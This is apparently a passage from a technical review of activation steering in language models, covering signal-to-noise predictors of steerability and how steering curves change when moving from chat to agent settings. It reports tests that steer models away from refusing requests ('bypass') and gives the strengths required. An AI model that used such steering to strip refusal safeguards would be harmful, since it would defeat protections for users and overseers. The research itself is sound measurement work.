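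Two features of the activations predicted how well steering would work. Each pair of answers gives its own difference in activations, and the first feature was how similar these differences were across pairs. When most of a behaviour's differences pointed in nearly the same direction as their average, steering had a larger average effect and pushed the wrong way on fewer questions. If the differences point in many directions, their average may describe few of the individual questions. The second feature was how clearly the two kinds of answer separated along the vector.

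Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, tested such predictors in six newer models and on 38 data sets about personality, truthfulness and safety. The best was a signal-to-noise ratio,

SNR = ‖v‖²/(total variance within kind 1 + total variance within kind 2),

where v is the difference of means. They measured steerability as the average change in the log-odds per unit of m. Across models, data sets and layers, its correlation with SNR was 0.76, and it remained 0.74 when they controlled for either the data set or the layer.

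The vector's length could explain part of this. A longer difference of means raises the SNR and, if it is added at its raw length, also has a larger effect per unit of m. But length can't explain everything, because agreement between pairs depends only on direction and was nearly as good a predictor, with correlations of 0.63 to 0.82 depending on the model.

Bhattarai and Alhanai also built artificial activations in which they knew the true direction. In these, the SNR closely tracked how well the difference of means recovered that direction (a rank correlation of 0.91) and was only weakly related to how many other features were active at once. This supports the idea that steering works when the difference of means finds the right direction, at least if the concept is a straight line, as it was in the artificial data. They point out that their evidence is correlational, and that they tested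 multiple-choice answers and not whether free text stayed fluent.

A high SNR can help to choose a vector before a sweep, but the direct check is to run each prompt with and without steering and measure the change in log-odds. The experimenter should report the average change, the spread, and the share of prompts that shift in the wrong direction. If the log-odds change by the same amount on every prompt, the average is a fair summary, but the vector could still be acting on the answer word or the apparent evidence instead of the goal.

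### From single answers to agents

Researchers usually choose a steering strength in ordinary chat, where the model answers one message. The same model may behave differently as an agent that follows a set format, calls tools and reads their results. To compare the two settings, researchers often divide the effect of steering in the agent by its effect in chat, at a single strength. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (Pinto, 2026) shows that this ratio does not distinguish between two changes. The agent may need stronger steering to get the same effect, which pharmacologists call a loss of potency, or no amount of steering may produce as large an effect as it does in chat, which they call a loss of efficacy.

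The table shows the difference with invented numbers. The effect of steering at strength m is

E · m²/(m² + q²),

where E is the largest possible effect and q is the strength that produces half of it. In chat, E = 1 and q = 10. One agent needs twice the strength (E = 1, q = 20), while the other has a lower ceiling (E = 0.4, q = 10).

| Steering strength | Effect in chat | Ratio, agent that needs twice the strength | Ratio, agent with a lower ceiling |
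|---|---|---|---|
| m = 10 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| m = 20 | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.40 |
| m = 40 | 0.94 | 0.85 | 0.40 |

The two agents look identical at m = 10, so telling them apart requires the rest of the curve. With stronger steering, the first comes close to the effect in chat, while the second stays at 40% of it.

Pinto therefore measured whole curves in both settings, with about 200 prompts per test. Some of the tests steered models away from refusing requests ("bypass"), and others steered them towards the target behaviour ("induce"). The table gives the strength that produces half the effect, along with the range of the ratio across strengths:

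| Model and test | Half-effect strength, chat | Half-effect strength, agent | Agent effect divided by chat effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, induce | 4.8 | 5.9 | 0.07 to 1.11 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, induce | 17.8 | 17.5 | 0.91 to 2.01 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, induce | 33.0 | 20.6 | 0.84 to 10.05 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, bypass | 17.0 | 6.2 | 0.87 to 2.61 |
| OLMo-2-7B, bypass | 17.9 | 12.4 | 0.59 to 3.88 |

In every row, the ratio is above 1 at some strengths and below 1 at others, so someone who tested only one strength could conclude that the agent is either easier or harder to steer. Llama needed stronger steering as an agent, while Qwen2.5-7B and OLMo needed weaker steering. The change for Qwen2.5-3B was not significant. Gemma-3-12B, which Pinto added later, needed only 62% of the strength it needed in chat.

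The largest effects were nearly the same in the two settings, but Pinto does not conclude that steering is equally effective in both. Steering can't push the refusal rate below zero, so a bypass test reaches the same floor however often the unsteered model refuses.

Coherence matters here too, as one excluded test shows. When Pinto steered OLMo as an agent towards the target behaviour, the measured response was almost complete at m = 30 but vanished at m = 43, where only 1% of the output was still coherent. The fitted curve suggested that the agent needed about 20 more units of steering than the chat model, but the point where the measured response first reached one half suggested 3.6 fewer.

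It's unclear why the half-effect strength changes. The activations were 9 to 14% shorter in the agent setting, so a given vector was relatively larger there. This would explain why some agents need less steering but not why Llama needs more. Before running the test, Pinto predicted that Gemma would need stronger steering as an agent, but it needed weaker steering. Only Llama appeared to need more, and that result was no longer statistically significant under a stricter rule for which strengths to include. Pinto is an independent researcher working alone, and no one has yet reported a replication.

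The practical control is to remeasure the curve in the setting where the agent will act, at several steering strengths and with random vectors for comparison. Pinto's agents used dummy tools with fixed outputs, so the results don't show what happens when an agent's actions change its later situation.

Long tasks add another difficulty because the agent may face the same choice many times. Suppose it can abandon a goal at any of ten steps and never returns to it. To reach the goal half the time, it must stay on course with a probability of 93% at each step, or log-odds of 2.6. With a slope of 0.5 per coin, the switch point for the whole task is about five coins higher than for a single step. Steering that adds the same offset at every step would move both switch points equally, but a researcher who had measured only single answers would predict the wrong switch point for the task.
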